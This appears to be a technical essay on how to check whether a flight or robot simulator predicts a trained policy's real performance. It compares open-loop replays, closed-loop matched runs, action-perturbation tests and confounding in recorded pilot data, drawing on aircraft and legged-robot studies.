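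The largest density ratio gives an upper limit of 20 × 0.2%, or 4%. This is about twice the true figure because the factor of 20 also applies to errors in A, which the policy visits less often than A appears in the data. If the team knows the error rate in each region, it can get a more accurate estimate by weighting those rates by the policy's own shares, as in the calculation above. In thirty dimensions, the team would first have to estimate the density ratios from data.

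The team may also fail to notice that B is a problem. Out of 1,000 independent validation steps, about 20 fall in B, and the chance that all 20 are correct is 0.95^20, or 36 percent. Successive steps of a flight resemble each other, so 1,000 recorded steps contain less information than 1,000 independent ones.

The example also assumes that the policy and the validation flights visit the same part of region B. If the flights reached only 30 degrees and the policy holds 40, the 5 percent does not apply to the policy, and dividing the envelope more finely would give an infinite density ratio.

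### Are such bounds too loose to be useful?

An engineer could reasonably object that these bounds are too loose to certify a simulator. With γ = 0.99, the effective run is 100 steps, or two seconds of flight. If each step earns between 0 and 1, the total lies between 0 and 100, so the gap cannot exceed 100. A team that wrongly uses the validation average of 0.2% as the policy's own error rate gets a maximum gap of about 20. The policy's actual rate of 2.1% gives a maximum of 204, and the largest density ratio gives 392. Both exceed 100, so they guarantee nothing, even for two seconds of a fight that may last five minutes.

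Some of the looseness is avoidable. As Lobel and Parr explain, the usual proof counts more probability as misplaced at every step, until the total exceeds 1. They instead track the probability on which simulation and reality still agree. If the simulator is wrong at most 2 percent of the time in every state, at least 98 percent of that probability remains after each step. For γ = 0.99, the original lemma then bounds the gap at 198, while theirs bounds it at 66.

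No proof can lower the bound of 66 on the error in predicted return without further assumptions. Lobel and Parr show this with a two-state system that gives a reward of 1 per step in one state and nothing in the other. Suppose the simulator stays in the rewarding state forever, but the real system has a 2 percent chance per step of moving permanently to the other state, as with an aircraft that occasionally goes out of control. Over an effective run of 100 steps, the simulator predicts a return of 100, while the actual return is 34. With an effective run of 10,000 steps, the gap reaches 99.5 percent of the maximum. Their bound also requires a limit on the error in every state, which an average validation error does not provide.

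The objection is right about certification, because a team that relied on these bounds would reject practically every simulator, including good ones. The lemma itself is an equality, though. The bounds are loose because they assume that every error changes predicted performance as much as an error possibly could, and that all errors change it in the same direction. But a policy that reacts to speed and attitude corrects many small disturbances within a few steps, and in those cases V hardly differs between the two next states.

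The bounds are more convincing as a warning that a low average error on validation data cannot by itself establish that a simulator predicts a policy's performance, because the worst cases exist. Adding flights of the same kind helps little. It makes the estimate of the average more precise, but the density ratio still multiplies whatever error the simulator has. It helps more to move flights to the states the policy visits. If half of the validation steps in the example lay in region B, the largest density ratio would fall from 20 to 1.2, and the validation average would be 2.6%, slightly above the 2.1% average under the policy.

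The effect appears in experiments as well as in worst-case analysis. Ross and Bagnell fitted linear models to data from a simulated helicopter, which stood in for the real system, and used the models to compute controllers for hovering. The data came from states near the desired position, from flights by an expert controller, or from flights by the same expert with noise added to its commands. When the data distribution was fixed, only one of these three sources led to good hovering in each of two test conditions. An iterative method that also collected data with its own learned policies succeeded with all three.

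### Errors that need no validation

The lemma also shows which errors a team can ignore. If V is the same at s′_sim and s′_real, the step adds nothing to the gap, however different the two states look. Dann and colleagues give the example of a television playing static in the background. A simulator without the static would predict the next image poorly, but it would predict every policy's reward perfectly, assuming no policy reacts to the static.

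Ordinary accuracy scores work poorly in such cases because they add up errors in different units, and whether an error of one knot is worse than an error of one degree depends on the state. Luo and colleagues measure each error by how much it changes V. This puts all errors in units of reward, so the result is the same whether speed is in knots or meters per second. They also observe that a model may need high accuracy in a few critical states, while larger errors are acceptable elsewhere.

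A model can be less accurate on average but more accurate where accuracy matters most. Dann and colleagues compared two models of a simulated pendulum, one trained in the standard way and the other trained using a search for its errors. The second model had a higher average error (0.076 against 0.055) but a lower error in the regions where the motion is most sensitive (0.081 against 0.178). On four other systems both errors fell, so this trade-off doesn't always occur.

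Teams should be more careful with errors that cancel than with errors that have no effect on V. The lemma adds errors with their signs, so a simulator that overstates reward in hard turns and understates it in dives may still predict the total correctly. A new opponent can change how often the policy turns and dives, and the errors then no longer cancel. An error with no effect on V is harmless without being offset by another, although it may still matter in a different task.

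## Why open-loop checks can approve the wrong region

The gap between predicted and real performance depends on how the real aircraft responds in the states the policy visits. Most test teams have only recordings of earlier flights by human pilots or older controllers. In an open-loop check, engineers feed the recorded commands to the simulator and compare its output with the recorded motion. The commands are fixed in advance, so nothing that happens in the simulator can change them.

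In the simplest open-loop check, a pilot holds the aircraft in steady flight, moves the stick to one side, holds it there for a second and lets go. Engineers apply the same input to the simulator and compare its response with the aircraft's. Regulators approve airline training simulators in much the same way, by requiring the simulated response to stay within set tolerances of flight recordings for a list of maneuvers. Engineers can also replay the control inputs from a whole recorded flight, which covers more states.

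### One step ahead and many steps ahead

Let s_t be the recorded state at step t and a_t the recorded action. In a one-step check, the simulator starts again from the recorded state every time:

f_sim(s_t, a_t), compared with s_{t+1}

In a many-step replay, it starts from a recorded state only once and then continues from its own output, ŝ:

ŝ_{t+1} = f_sim(ŝ_t, a_t), with ŝ_0 = s_0

Training a policy is more like the many-step replay, since the simulator has no recorded states to return to.

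*Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) sets out the standard bound on how error grows in such a replay. Let ε be the largest one-step error in the region the replay passes through, and let L be the most by which one simulator step can stretch the difference between two states. After each step, the error is at most L times the previous error plus ε. After K steps it is therefore at most

ε × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(K−1))

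Over 100 steps, or two seconds of the pursuit, this comes to about 20ε if L is 0.95, 100ε if L is 1, and 2,600ε if L is 1.05. A one-step check measures ε but not L.

A simulator with a lower one-step error can be worse over many steps. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a learned simulator by using each to plan routes to a goal. Their one-step errors were 0.83, 0.41 and 0.12, where 1 is the error from assuming that nothing moves. For nearby goals, planning succeeded 78, 84 and 94 percent of the time, so the most accurate version did best. For more distant goals, with the larger of two step budgets, the success rates were 80, 14 and 26 percent.

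### The other meaning of "open-loop" in driving

Researchers on self-driving cars use "open-loop evaluation" to mean a test of the policy rather than the simulator. As *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) describes it, the tester replays recorded expert driving and measures how closely the policy imitates it. This test needs no simulator, so a good result is no evidence that a simulator is accurate. The driving results are still useful here because researchers have scored the same policies in both open and closed loop. According to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), one reason the scores disagree is that open-loop evaluation tests a policy in the states the expert visited, rather than the states the policy itself reaches in closed loop.

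*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published scores for planners, the policies that choose a car's path. For seven planners, the distance between the planned and recorded paths did not predict the closed-loop driving score. The rank correlation was −0.36 (p = 0.43), while a useful error measure would have a strongly negative correlation. The planner with the smallest distance had the second-worst driving score.

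NAVSIM, a newer open-loop benchmark, did much better. It checks whether a four-second plan avoids collisions, stays on the road and makes progress, and its overall score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop score across eight planners. One planner, SafeDrive, had the best collision and road-keeping scores and ranked third in NAVSIM, but only fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to excessive caution. A car that drives slightly too slowly loses little distance in four seconds, but over a whole route it can miss a green light, fall behind and run out of time.

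Other cars in NAVSIM follow their recorded paths whatever the tested car does. *LaWanle* (2026) points out that even the benchmark's second version, which adds views rendered near the human driver's path, never shows a model the view that would result from its own plan. Eight planners are a small sample, and repeated closed-loop runs of one planner can differ by about five points. The closed-loop benchmark is also a simulator, so these correlations don't show how well either score predicts driving on real roads.

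### Somebody else's commands

Replaying a recorded flight tests the simulator only on the states and actions in that flight. Suppose that in the pursuit, human pilots feel the aircraft shake at an angle of attack of 25 degrees and ease off. The recordings then contain many states near 25 degrees, but always with a command to lower the nose. A learned policy that keeps pulling takes an action that was never recorded in those states. The simulator can reproduce every recorded flight perfectly and still get the response to that pull wrong. A chart of the speeds and angles in the data would not reveal the problem, because it doesn't show which actions the pilots took in each state.

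The policy also changes during training, while the recordings stay the same. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) measured the effect in ScienceWorld, a text-based environment in which an agent types commands and reads the results. The experiment kept one learned simulator fixed while a policy trained in it. On the steps the policy took, the share of results the simulator predicted exactly fell from 81 to 68 percent. A second simulator, which kept learning as its own policy trained, stayed between 84 and 86 percent. Because the first simulator was fixed, its decline came from the change in the steps on which it was tested, and replaying old recordings would have given the same score throughout.

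### Averages over easy flying

Test teams often reduce a replay to one average error. In the earlier two-region example, this average hid the simulator's poor accuracy at high angles of attack because few recorded steps came from that region. *Critical Interval MSE* (2026) reports a similar problem with robot arms. When researchers compare a policy's commands with those in logged demonstrations, most of the average error comes from motion that hardly matters, such as moving toward an object, while success depends on the short grasp. Averaging the error over only the critical intervals, such as the grasp, gave a stronger correlation with real success.

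A team validating a simulator could do the same for the seconds before a shot. But it would have to know which seconds are critical, and that depends on the policy's tactics. Choosing different intervals won't help if the recordings don't include the critical maneuver.

### Replaying an unstable aircraft

Long replays reveal growing error, but they can also reject a good simulator. In *Application of Parameter Estimation to Highly Unstable Aircraft*, Maine and Murray (1986) used flight data from the X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings. They fed the recorded control-surface positions into a model of the airframe without the flight control computer, and adjusted the model until its motion matched the recording. They measured misfit by summing the squared differences from the measurements, weighted by sensor noise. For one six-second maneuver, they got the misfit down to about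 1.6 with much effort. Changing only the starting angle of attack, by 0.01 degrees, raised it to 754,150.

In flight, the X-29's computer constantly moved the control surfaces to correct small deviations. A replay applies the same movements to the simulated aircraft, but they correct the real aircraft's deviations, not the simulated one's. An error of 0.01 degrees that doubled every half second would reach 41 degrees in six seconds. No team knows the starting state well enough to prevent this, so a failed replay of an unstable airframe is weak evidence against the model. Shorter replays leave less time for errors to build up, but they again hide how those errors grow.

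Maine and Murray found a compromise. After each step, their program moves the simulated state part of the way toward the measured one:

corrected state = simulated state + K × (measurement − simulated measurement)

With K = 0, this is an ordinary many-step replay. If K is 1 for every state variable, and sensors measure them all, the simulator restarts from the measurements at each step, as in a one-step check. Maine and Murray corrected only the pitch rate, because they trusted that sensor more than the one for angle of attack. The calculation, which had taken a series of laborious interactive sessions, now ran in a single batch, and most cases converged in two iterations. They warn that large corrections make the estimates doubtful. A validation team using this method should report the size of the corrections along with the remaining error, because large corrections can keep that error small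 even when the model is bad.

### Feedback can hide errors too

A team can also avoid the divergence by replaying the pilot's recorded stick movements and letting a simulated flight control computer move the surfaces. Because the computer reacts to the simulated motion, it corrects many of the simulator's errors along with the aircraft's own deviations.

The textbook chapter *Robust Performance* gives an example with two simple systems. Let y be the output and u the command:

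system 1: rate of change of y = −y + 100u

system 2: rate of change of y = +y + 100u

Consider two systems with output y and input u, one governed by dy/dt = −y + 100u and the other by dy/dt = y + 100u. With no input, the first settles to zero and the second grows without limit from any nonzero start. If a controller sets u = r − y, where r is the desired output, the rates become −101y + 100r and −99y + 100r, and the two systems behave almost identically. With feedback this strong, a simulator could get the natural stability of an airframe wrong and still match data recorded with the controller running.

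The reverse also happens. If system 1 gains two extra lags of 0.025 seconds each, its open-loop response barely changes, but the same feedback makes it unstable. El Hariry and colleagues found the same kind of sensitivity when they added delays to learned flight controllers. The chapter also describes the Vinnicombe metric, which measures the distance between systems under feedback on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0.98 for the pair that differs only in the lags and 0.02 for the pair with opposite open-loop stability. The metric applies to linear systems, so for a fighter at high angles of attack it could at best describe small motions around one flight condition.

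An error that feedback hides is harmless only while the feedback works. A learned policy may push a control surface to its stop, where the computer can't correct any further and the error affects the motion in full. A simulator can therefore pass a stick replay with gentle inputs and still fail in a hard turn.

### An audit of a learned simulator

Few tests address whether these problems change which simulators produce good policies. The survey *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026) finds that test suites for learned simulators usually score predictions without acting on them. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) scored predictions and also trained policies in the simulators.

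The audit concerns the Robotic World Model, a published neural network that simulates ANYmal D, a four-legged robot with twelve motorized joints. The network predicts the robot's next state, a set of 45 numbers, from the last 32 states and commands. It makes fifty predictions per simulated second, and policies train on stretches of 100 predicted steps. The public release contains the code, one trained network and 200 seconds of data. The data come from ten simulated episodes of trotting on flat ground, with no falls.

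Singh rebuilt the network and confirmed that its outputs, losses and gradients matched the released code exactly. The audit then measured several groups of simulators. Some were compressed copies of the network, made by rounding its weights, deleting some of them, or removing some of its units.

| Group | Simulators | Independent test recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Main pool | 97 (57 trained, 40 compressed copies) | 4 |
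| Five-split pool, with each episode held out once | 255 (55 trained, 200 compressed copies) | 20 |
| Other network designs | 38 | 4 |
| Released network | 1, plus 8 compressed copies | 20, possibly used in its training |
| Simulators trained or fine-tuned on new physics data | 22 | 40 of expert walking, 67 mixed |

Eleven trained simulators belong to both of the first two pools. The number of recordings matters more than the number of simulators. Singh first counted 3,200 overlapping test stretches, but they came from only four independent ones. The worst 5 percent of the 3,200 contained 92.6 percent of the total error, and they all came from two short pieces of data that had been sampled repeatedly.

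#### What one-step checks missed

Singh compared networks trained only to predict one step ahead from true states with networks trained on their own predictions. The audit also tested pruned copies, which had the smallest 30 percent of their weights deleted. "Skill" here means how much better a simulator does than a forecast that nothing will change.

| | 1 step | 24 steps | 100 steps | 368 steps |
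|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of one-step training, relative to training on own predictions | 0.90 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Skill kept after 30% pruning | 90% | 83% | 39% | −41% |

A one-step check would have chosen the worse training method and passed the pruned copy. At 100 steps, the length of the stretches used for training policies, that copy had lost most of its skill, and at 368 steps its predictions were worse than a forecast of no change. Brief further training repaired it. Among the 57 trained simulators in the main pool, those with lower one-step error tended to have higher 100-step error (rank correlation −0.50). Across the whole main pool, 100-step error correlated much more strongly with eight-step error (0.84) than with one-step error (0.32). In the five-split pool, where most simulators were compressed copies, one-step error was also a reasonably good predictor of 100-step error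 (0.78).

#### Policies that left the data

Singh then trained policies in some of the simulators and tested them in a hand-built physics model of the robot instead of on the real robot, which the audit never used. The developers' own policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes in this model, so walking was possible in it.

Policies trained in three of the rebuilt simulators earned more predicted reward than a policy trained in the released network, but they fell in every episode in the physics model. Their simulated states and commands lay 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of the developers' policy, compared with 1.9 times for the policy trained in the released network. The rebuilt simulators' training data contained no falls, and the simulators predicted a fall in at most 0.2 percent of simulated episodes. Their predicted reward therefore did not discourage the policies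 from moving in ways that would topple the robot. Replaying recordings of good walking could not reveal this flaw.

Singh generated 6 million steps in the physics model and trained new simulators on them, but the extra data did not solve the problem. The better of the two simulators trained on the full set predicted the physics model more accurately than the released network did at 1, 8 and 100 steps. Yet the developers' policy fell in 39 percent of episodes in this simulator, compared with none in the released network. Singh attributes part of this failure to poor scaling of the state variables and too little training.

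#### Better predictions, worse policies

The next experiment gradually changed the released network, which was known to work. Singh fine-tuned it on data from the physics model and tested 18 of the resulting copies by training two or three policies in each, 40 in all. All 18 copies predicted held-out walking more accurately than the original, both one and eight steps ahead. But 13 of them failed, meaning that most of the policies trained in each scored below 0.15 for walking. Standing still scores 0.07, and the developers' policy scores 0.94. At the original learning rate, 20 fine-tuning steps were enough to make every copy fail.

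Only two of the 18 copies had a lower error than the original at 100 steps, so a longer replay would have given some warning. The held-out data came from the developers' policy walking well, while a new policy stumbles through many other states as it learns. Testing in the wrong region could therefore explain the failures, but the audit doesn't isolate this cause. The released network makes five predictions at each step, and training reduces a policy's reward when they disagree. Fine-tuning increased this disagreement in most copies, and the larger penalty may have kept new policies from learning to walk.

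#### Running a trusted policy inside the simulator

Singh also ran the developers' policy inside the released network and each of the 18 copies, and recorded how well it followed its speed commands and how much the five predictions disagreed. This is a closed-loop check, because the policy reacts to the simulator's output. The two measures' rankings of the 19 simulators had correlations of 0.84 and 0.79 with how well the simulators' policies walked, while eight-step error ranked them partly in reverse. A position paper, *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026), also recommends running fixed policies in both the simulator and the real environment, and calls checks that keep supplying recorded states "often insufficient" on their own.

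This result calls for caution because all 19 simulators descend from one network, and Singh deliberately chose copies near the point where policies stop walking. Almost any check would look good compared with one that ranks simulators backward. The test may also measure only how much a copy differs from the simulator in which the trusted policy learned to walk. A team building its first simulator may have no trusted policy, and even a good one may not visit the states that a new policy will reach.

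#### Tests that were not settled

Singh fixed the decision rules before taking the measurements, though only the project's own records confirm the dates. None of the main tests of whether a check predicts good policies gave a clear answer. A study of the released network and eight compressed copies did not settle whether 100-step error ranks simulators by the reward their policies earn in the physics model. Results were also unclear for two checks that need no recorded future. One measures how fast small errors grow, and Singh compared it with one-step error. The other tests whether predicted joint angles agree with predicted joint speeds, and Singh compared it with eight-step error.

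The study of 19 simulators left the same two comparisons open. It also did not settle whether 100-step error ranks simulators by walking (correlation 0.16, 95 percent interval −0.34 to 0.65). Secondary comparisons of eight-step error with 368-step error and with the share of simulated falls were inconclusive. The favorable results for the trusted policy came from secondary tests.

Accuracy still matters when the errors are large. Once Singh added the eight compressed copies to the 19 simulators, 100-step error did rank them by walking performance, with a correlation of 0.47. But the evidence comes from one robot with one gait, and the policies were immature, with even the best in the compression study falling in 31 to 45 percent of episodes. The audit gives good reason to distrust short-horizon checks, but its support for any particular replacement is much weaker.

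### When an open-loop check is the better choice

Suo, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning for Mechanical Ventilation Control*, make the case for open-loop checks. A ventilator pushes air into a patient's lungs, and its controller adjusts a valve so that the pressure follows a target curve. Suo and colleagues trained a neural network to simulate a ventilator connected to an artificial lung, and then trained controllers in the simulator. They judged the simulator by its open-loop distance from the real system:

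distance = average over command sequences from D of [sum over T steps of |simulated state − real state|]

D is a probability distribution over command sequences. For each sequence, the simulator and the real system receive the same commands, and each continues from its own previous state. Suo and colleagues call this "a more reliable description of transfer" than measures with feedback, because it minimizes hard-to-analyze interactions between policy and simulator. The examples from control theory support them. In closed loop, a controller can hide one simulator error and magnify another, so the result may reflect the controller more than the simulator. An open-loop check also lets a team compare many simulators on identical inputs.

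The method suited the ventilator for several reasons. Suo and colleagues added random pulses to the commands of a safe conventional controller, so that D covered commands near those a good controller would use. They simulated only the inhalation. The long exhalation that follows returns the lung close to its starting state, so errors are unlikely to build up from one breath to the next. Their learned controller adds a correction to the conventional one, and a penalty during training limits this correction to keep the controller from overfitting the simulator. This approach worked significantly better than using the controller that scored best in the simulator.

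On the physical test lung, the learned controllers followed the target pressure more closely than the best conventional controller for each lung setting tested. This result supports the approach as a whole, and the open-loop distance is only one part of it.

The pursuit meets none of these conditions. A fight can last 300 seconds without returning to its starting state, the airframe needs constant correction, and training can move the policy far from any recorded command. A test team can meet some of them by cutting the fight into segments of a few seconds and including the flight control computer in the simulator. The team must also draw the commands from maneuvers the policy flies, since D determines which region the check can approve.

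## Testing the simulator's response to the policy's own actions

Action-conditioned validation tests whether the simulator predicts the effect of the particular actions a policy takes, in the states where it takes them. The test team draws pairs (s, a) from the policy's visited states and compares

f_sim(s, a) with f_real(s, a)

for each pair. Where chance affects the next state, the team compares the two ranges of outcomes.

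*Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2023) defines a stricter standard. A simulator is "interventionally correct" if, for every starting condition and every sequence of actions, its distribution of outcomes equals the one the real system would produce if somebody imposed those actions. Such a simulator would also correctly predict the distribution of outcomes under any policy that chooses its actions from earlier observations. Nobody can check every action sequence for an aircraft, so action-conditioned validation requires this property only in the states the policy visits.

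To predict the performance of a finished policy, it is enough for the simulator to be accurate in the states the policy visits and for the actions it takes there. For training, the simulator must also be accurate for nearby actions, because the algorithm improves a policy by comparing alternatives. If the simulator mispredicts the effect of pulling slightly harder, training can change the policy in the wrong direction, even if the simulator predicts the effects of all the policy's current actions perfectly.

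### Four procedures

| Procedure | What goes into the simulator | What the team compares |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | The measured starting state of a real run and all the commands the policy issued in it | Simulated and recorded motion over the run |
| Short segments | Measured states from many points in the run, each with the policy's commands for the next second or so | Simulated and recorded states at the end of each segment |
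| Matched runs | The measured starting state and the policy itself | Motion, events and outcome in the simulated and real runs |
| Deliberate changes | The policy's actions with small, known changes added | Simulated and real change in the motion |

Replaying the policy's commands is still an open-loop check, but it tests the simulator in the states the policy visits. *Hydra-0* (2026) reports this kind of test on a learned video simulator for robots, using 300 recorded runs by five policies on six tasks. The simulator received the true first image of each run and the recorded motion of the robot's arm, and a person who did not know which policy was acting judged whether the simulated attempt succeeded. The policies never received the simulated images, so this kind of test cannot show how a policy would react to the simulator's errors. As with the X-29, a long replay can also diverge even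 if the simulator is good.

Short segments avoid most of that divergence. A team could cut a one-minute fight into sixty segments and sort them by angle of attack to see where the simulator errs. But short segments don't show how errors build up over a whole fight. Each restart also needs the complete state. A flight recorder may omit some of it, such as values stored inside the flight control computer, and a wrong guess for a missing value then looks like a simulator error.

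Matched runs let the policy react to the results of its own actions in both the simulator and the real system. In the protocol of *Inertial Video World Models* (2026), the policy makes its first decision from the same image in both runs. In the simulated run, it then receives only what the simulator generates, for up to 113 steps. According to the defense magazine ADBR, the X-62A's flights against simulated adversaries used varying starting conditions and simulated weapons. Simulated adversaries make a flight easier to match in a simulator, because the same adversary software can run on the ground. However, once the simulated and real aircraft follow different paths, the policy issues different commands to each, and the comparison no longer shows which error came first.

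A team can learn more from short segments and matched runs together than from either alone. If the segments agree but the matched runs do not, small errors are probably building up, or the policy's reactions are magnifying them. If the segments disagree but the matched runs agree, the policy is probably correcting the simulator's errors.

### When the action depends on the situation

A team with few flights by the policy may not be able to identify the effect of an action at all from its much larger stock of flights by human pilots. In the earlier example, pilots eased off when they felt the aircraft shake at an angle of attack of 25 degrees. Suppose now that the aircraft shakes in only half of the turns, when the airflow starts to break away from the wing, and that the pilots pull hard in the other half. The recorder does not log the shaking.

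| Airflow | Share of turns | What pilots do | Speed a hard pull would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 50% | Pull hard | 20 knots |
| Shaking | 50% | Ease off | 60 knots |

Every recorded hard pull reduced airspeed by 20 knots, so a simulator that always predicts a 20-knot loss matches the recordings exactly. A learned policy that cannot sense the shaking pulls hard with or without it and loses 40 knots on average. More flights by the same pilots would not reveal the error. The shaking is a confounder, a factor that influences both the action and its result.

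Cornish and colleagues show that even an infinite number of such recordings cannot certify a simulator as interventionally correct without further assumptions. But recordings can prove a simulator wrong. Suppose a hard pull always costs between 0 and 100 knots. Nobody knows what it would have cost in the turns where the pilots eased off, so the average over all turns lies between

0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10 knots and 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 100 = 60 knots.

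A simulator that predicts 5 knots is wrong regardless of what the pilots felt, but one that predicts 20 knots passes the test even though the true figure is 40. Few recordings match a long sequence of actions in full, so the limits for such sequences become too wide to be useful. Cornish and colleagues narrow the limits by considering only cases in which the states along the way made the sequence likely. Their method requires a finite set of actions, so a team would have to sort continuous stick movements into groups.

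Flights by the learned policy make confounding easier to avoid, because the team can log everything the policy receives. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) gives two conditions under which recordings identify the average effect of an action. The choice of action must depend only on logged information and independent randomness, and the recordings must include every action of interest in every relevant situation. A policy without randomness can meet the first condition but not the second, because it always takes the same action in the same situation. A safety pilot who takes over when the aircraft shakes also reintroduces confounding, because only the smooth runs continue.

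Even when the recorder logs everything relevant, actions can be too closely tied to the state or to each other for analysts to separate their effects. In *Parameter Identification for X-31A at High Angles of Attack*, Weiss, Rohlf and Plaetschke tried to measure the effect of each control on a research fighter that flew at angles of attack up to 70 degrees. Its flight control computer moved the trailing-edge flaps together with the vanes that deflect the engine's thrust, and moved the canards (small wings near the nose) in step with the angle of attack. Weiss and colleagues therefore could not tell from the data how much each contributed. They had to set the canards' effect to its predicted value before estimating the rest, so the flights provided no independent check of that value. They did find some errors, including a strong tendency to roll in response to sideslip that the wind tunnel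 had predicted at angles of attack between 30 and 40 degrees and the flights did not confirm. Engineers changed this value in the aerodynamic database in 1992.

Learned simulators can also fail by predicting what the expert usually does instead of what the action would cause. In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator on runs in which an agent pushes a block. The agent always moved toward the block when it was far away, so the simulator could predict the agent's next position in those states while largely ignoring the action. The simulator then performed poorly on a task that required avoiding the block, although the training data had included each of the positions and movements separately. Simulators that received exact positions instead of images also got worse on such tasks. A hand-built flight simulator computes the effect of each command from equations, but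 coefficients fitted to correlated flight data can still assign an effect to the wrong control.

### Changing the actions on purpose

A team can separate the action from the situation by changing the action for reasons that have nothing to do with the situation. Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, add a small change δ to one action and compare its real and simulated effects:

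Δ_real = f_real(s, a + δ) − f_real(s, a)

Δ_sim = f_sim(s, a + δ) − f_sim(s, a)

error = |Δ_sim − Δ_real| ÷ |Δ_real|

A perfect simulator scores 0, and one that ignores the change scores 1. A constant offset in the predicted state cancels in the subtraction, so a simulator can score well even when its ordinary state error is large. It can also score badly when that error is small.

Gaggar and colleagues trained versions of a learned simulator on 100,000 steps each. The version trained on expert runs and the version trained on expert runs with random noise added to the actions had similar state errors. But the version trained with noise predicted the effects of changed actions about 16 percent better in a cube-pushing task and about 48 percent better in a peg-insertion task. A team that compared only state errors would have seen little reason to prefer it. Scoring these predictions requires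 returning the system to exactly the same state for each action, which limits the score to simulated experiments for now. Gaggar and colleagues leave open how closely the score relates to success in planning.

*Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry* (2026) points out that a simulator's output can change with the action but in the wrong direction, so it recommends comparing directions as well as checking for a change. The error formula above compares directions implicitly, since a response of the right size in the opposite direction scores 2.

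Flight-test engineers can measure how an aircraft responds to each control surface without returning it to the same state. In *Real-Time Estimation of Bare-Airframe Frequency Responses from Closed-Loop Data*, Grauer and Boucher explain that engineers add small oscillations to the flight control computer's command for each surface. Each surface gets its own set of frequencies, which helps analysts separate the effects. In one simulated example, two pairs of elevators moved for 20 seconds at 14 frequencies each, between 0.2 and 1.55 hertz. The computer's corrections make the inputs partly correlated, but standard methods still work if the correlation between any two inputs stays below about 0.9. Engineers first used this approach on the unstable X-29A, and later on the X-31 and many other aircraft.

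A validation team could feed the same oscillations to the simulator and compare its response with the aircraft's. This would test small movements around a steady flight condition, but not the effect of pulling the stick all the way back. In the pursuit, the aircraft may also spend only a second or two in the condition of interest. Larger oscillations are easier to measure, but they could change the course of the fight.

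### Changes that ordinary operation cannot reveal

Because deliberate changes use flight time and reduce performance somewhat, a team might prefer to keep updating the simulator with data from the policy's normal operation. Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026) study when this fails in *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*. They consider an operator who runs many similar units, such as shops, using the policy that works best in a simulator fitted to past data. Later, unrecorded conditions begin to drift. If a shop orders ten items and sells all ten, the operator doesn't learn whether the shop could have sold fifteen.

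Parikh and colleagues prove that the collected data cannot reveal a change confined to state-action pairs that no unit reaches. If units do sometimes try the changed pairs, any rule for detecting the change satisfies

(chance of detecting a real change) − (chance of a false alarm) ≤ p

where p is the chance, calculated for an unchanged system, that at least one unit tries one of those pairs. If p is zero, the rule detects a real change no more often than it raises a false alarm. In one of their examples, the action the policy never takes keeps improving. The simulator keeps its old value for that action however often the operator refits it, and the loss grows with the square of the time.

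Ordinary data may still be enough to get around this limit if one hidden factor affects both tried and untried actions and the operator knows how. For example, a team that observes a loss of engine thrust in gentle turns can predict its effect in hard turns. But flights that stay below 20 degrees won't reveal a new kind of stall that occurs only above 30 degrees.

Parikh and colleagues compared four strategies on a simulated fleet of 999 vending machines over 1,024 days. The policy chooses one of six order sizes for each machine, and demand can be low, medium or high. The gains below are for the case where unsold stock is expensive and demand across the fleet rises above what the machines stock, so sales do not show the rise directly.

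| Strategy | What the operator does | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Never recalibrate | Keeps the original simulator and policy | 0 (baseline) |
| Passive adaptation | Refits the simulator using only the results of the policy's own actions | 51% |
| Continuous exploration | Lets any machine try other orders at any time, with no limit on the loss | 35% or 50%, depending on the method |
| Randomized experiment | Assigns orders at random to a sample of machines for a fixed period, with a cap on the loss predicted by the simulator | 72% |

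Passive adaptation did this well because the operator knew how each level of demand affects sales at each order size. When the change reached only two of the nine zones, passive adaptation gained 12 to 18 percent at all but the slowest rate of change, while exploration did worse than never recalibrating. When unsold stock was cheap, no strategy gained more than about 3 percent.

When nothing had changed and mistakes caused large losses, the experiments usually reduced the fleet's value by about 2 percent compared with passive adaptation. Exploration ended 16 to 30 percent below the baseline with one method and 87 to 96 percent below it with the other. Choosing experiments at random worked about as well as choosing them by the simulator's ranking, so the simulator was mainly useful for deciding whether to test and estimating how much value the tests would lose.

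The proof about unreached pairs applies directly to flight testing, but the percentages do not, because a fleet of 999 machines can tolerate some bad orders and a flight-test program may have only one aircraft. Parikh and colleagues also prove that the real loss can exceed the cap by an amount that grows with the simulator's error at the tested actions. In flight, that excess could mean a crash. Their results favor small changes, planned in advance and confined to a few runs, over letting the policy explore freely in the air.

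### Measuring agreement

State error is easiest to interpret when plotted over time, with a separate curve for each variable. *Token-World* (2026), for example, reports the accuracy of a replay at four points, 80 steps apart, which shows how quickly the simulation degrades. The curve becomes less useful in matched runs once the two aircraft separate, because it then compares aircraft in different situations.

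Comparing when events occur can show agreement that state error hides. Suppose the simulated aircraft flies the same turn as the real one but starts it 0.4 seconds late. At 600 feet per second the two are 240 feet apart at any instant, although the maneuver is right. A small state error can also change an event. The gun zone in the simulated duel is only about 52 feet from center to edge at its far end, so a sideways error of 60 feet can decide whether a shot counts. A team should also count the events that occur in only one of the two runs. No time difference can be computed for these, so an average of time differences omits the worst disagreements.

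*GE-Sim 2.0* (2026) compares the outcomes of simulated and real robot runs one by one. Accuracy is the share of runs with the same outcome, precision is the share of simulated successes that were real successes, and recall is the share of real successes that the simulator reproduced. Overall success rates can hide poor agreement. If the policy succeeds in ten of twenty real runs and ten of twenty simulated ones, but only five of the successes match, the success rates are identical and the accuracy is 50 percent. Errors can also cancel between tasks, which is why *Inertial Video World Models* calculates the gap separately for opening and closing a drawer before averaging.

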